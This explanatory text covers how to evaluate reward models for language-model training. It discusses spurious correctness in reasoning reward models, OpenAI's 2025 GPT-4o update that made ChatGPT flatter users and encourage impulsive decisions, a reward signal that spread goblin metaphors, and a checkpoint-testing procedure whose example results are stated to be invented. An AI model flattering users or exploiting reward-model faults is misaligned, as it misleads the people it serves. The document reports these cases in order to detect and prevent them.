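Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Less accurate reward models are also usually more prone to over-optimization in longer training runs.

Some errors can speed up training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 points 30% of the time, an excellent one worth 1 point 0.1% of the time, and a bad one worth −1 the rest of the time. Under the formula above, a perfectly accurate reward model initially raises the log-odds of the mediocre answer about 260 times as fast as those of the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck writing mediocre answers. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would avoid this. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to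 stop penalizing errors that are probably harmless, then tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. The adjusted measure usually predicted the true gain better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so evaluators can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. It split each RewardBench 2 question into three pairs and left out the Ties subset, which makes the scores higher than on the original test. If mistakes on the three pairs were independent, a model that got 88% of pairs right would get all three right on only 68% of questions.

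| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Effect on the policy | It kept improving | Its performance collapsed |

Each reward model then provided the reward for training the same policy under the same settings. The policy gained a point if the reward model preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and the answer was not much too long. Otherwise it lost a point. The average reward rose steadily in both runs. But on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, one policy improved and the other got much worse, a difference that could not be predicted from the reward models' accuracy figures.

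Lai and colleagues looked for the explanation in the written reasons. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add lists without becoming any more sympathetic. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as

$$\frac{\text{correct choices whose reasons do not match the reference reasons}}{\text{all correct choices}}$$

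The rates for Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were 20.1% and 36.7% on RewardBench 2, 40.0% and 59.0% on HelpSteer3, and 36.9% and 62.4% on PPE-Preference.

A stricter score counts only choices that were right for matching reasons. Across the three benchmarks, its correlation with the trained policies' performance was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This comparison uses seven reward models, and the gap depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the strict score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The strict score still correlates more strongly, but with six models the difference could be due to chance.

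The reference reasons are a bigger concern. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote them and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of all the models tested, at 1.7% on RewardBench 2. On PPE-Preference its rate was 1.6%, although its accuracy there (62.7%) was below Qwen3-14B's. A judge that favours its own answers could produce this result even if its reasoning were no better than other models'. For two of the benchmarks, Gemini also saw the correct label and had to justify it, so its references may be plausible explanations unrelated to why people preferred the answer. The HelpSteer3 references are better grounded, because Gemini compiled them from human reviewers' comments.

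Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's matching against human judgement on 53 cases from HelpSteer3 and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. But the people judged only whether two explanations matched, not whether Gemini's explanation was right.

A difference in style might explain the gap between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Gemini was told to reject vague explanations, so a reward model that judged well but explained itself briefly would have a high rate. Gemini favouring itself would not directly explain the gap, since it is neither of the two models. Changing the answers would be a more direct test. If removing the bulleted list reverses the verdict, the reward model was relying on the list, whatever reasons it gave.

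Lai and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, one rewarded for correct choices and the other only for correct choices with matching reasons. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 was almost the same (89.2% and 89.8%), but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7, up from 53.9 before training. This supports checking the reasons, although the second version may simply have benefited from learning from a stronger model's explanations. Despite the second policy's higher average, its score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

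### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

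OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The update then went through four kinds of check.

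| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No release test measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It didn't measure flattery in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

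The user trial came closest to a field test, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training signal. A model that had learned to please users for a thumbs-up would probably do well. The expert testers had the most independent evidence, even though nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI says it was wrong to overrule them. It has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

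A more recent, mostly harmless case shows how such an error spreads. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit still spread to the other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. A slight tendency to agree with users would have been much harder to trace than mentions of goblins, which anyone can recognise.

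### A procedure for testing a reward model

A developer can find many of these problems with a few short training runs before committing to a long one.

1. **Write the rules first.** Choose the starting policy, the test prompts, the instructions for raters and a list of specific faults to look for, such as flattery or invented sources. Fix the stopping rule too.
2. **Try best-of-n.** Generate a few hundred answers to each prompt and have people rate the highest-scoring answer for several values of *n*. If quality falls as *n* rises, the reward model has a fault that training may exploit.
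3. **Run short training.** Start from the policy that the developer intends to release, since a reward model that suits one policy may not suit another. Repeat the run with different random seeds and save checkpoints along the way.
4. **Collect fresh answers.** Have each checkpoint answer prompts that the developer used for neither the reward model nor the policy.
5. **Get blind human ratings.** Have raters compare a checkpoint's answer with the last accepted checkpoint's, in random order and as blind as in a random audit. Have specialists check factual claims.
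6. **Look for the listed faults separately.** Raters may enjoy flattery as much as users did, so a preference vote alone can miss it.
7. **Apply the stopping rule.** Continue only while both the ratings and the fault rates pass.

One possible rule is to accept a checkpoint if raters prefer it to the previous one in at least 55% of 400 comparisons and no listed fault appears in more than 10% of its answers. At 55%, the margin of error is about five points, so the new checkpoint is probably better. The results below are invented.

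| Checkpoint | Reward model's score | Preferred to the last accepted checkpoint | Answers with flattery | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | – | 4% | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 60% | 4% | Accept |
| 2 | 1.5 | 57% | 6% | Accept |
| 3 | 2.1 | 52% | 13% | Stop and keep checkpoint 2 |

By the reward model's score alone, checkpoint 3 is the best of the four. The raters' votes are not enough to show that it is worse than checkpoint 2, but the rate of flattery has more than doubled. The limit should be much lower for dangerous faults. If 400 answers contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three, so the developer also needs the methods for rare cases.

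Since the developer chose the checkpoint partly for its results, the checkpoint needs a final round of ratings on unused prompts. If over-optimization sets in early, the developer can train a new reward model on fresh comparisons between the accepted policy's own answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to true quality. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which they had not tested.
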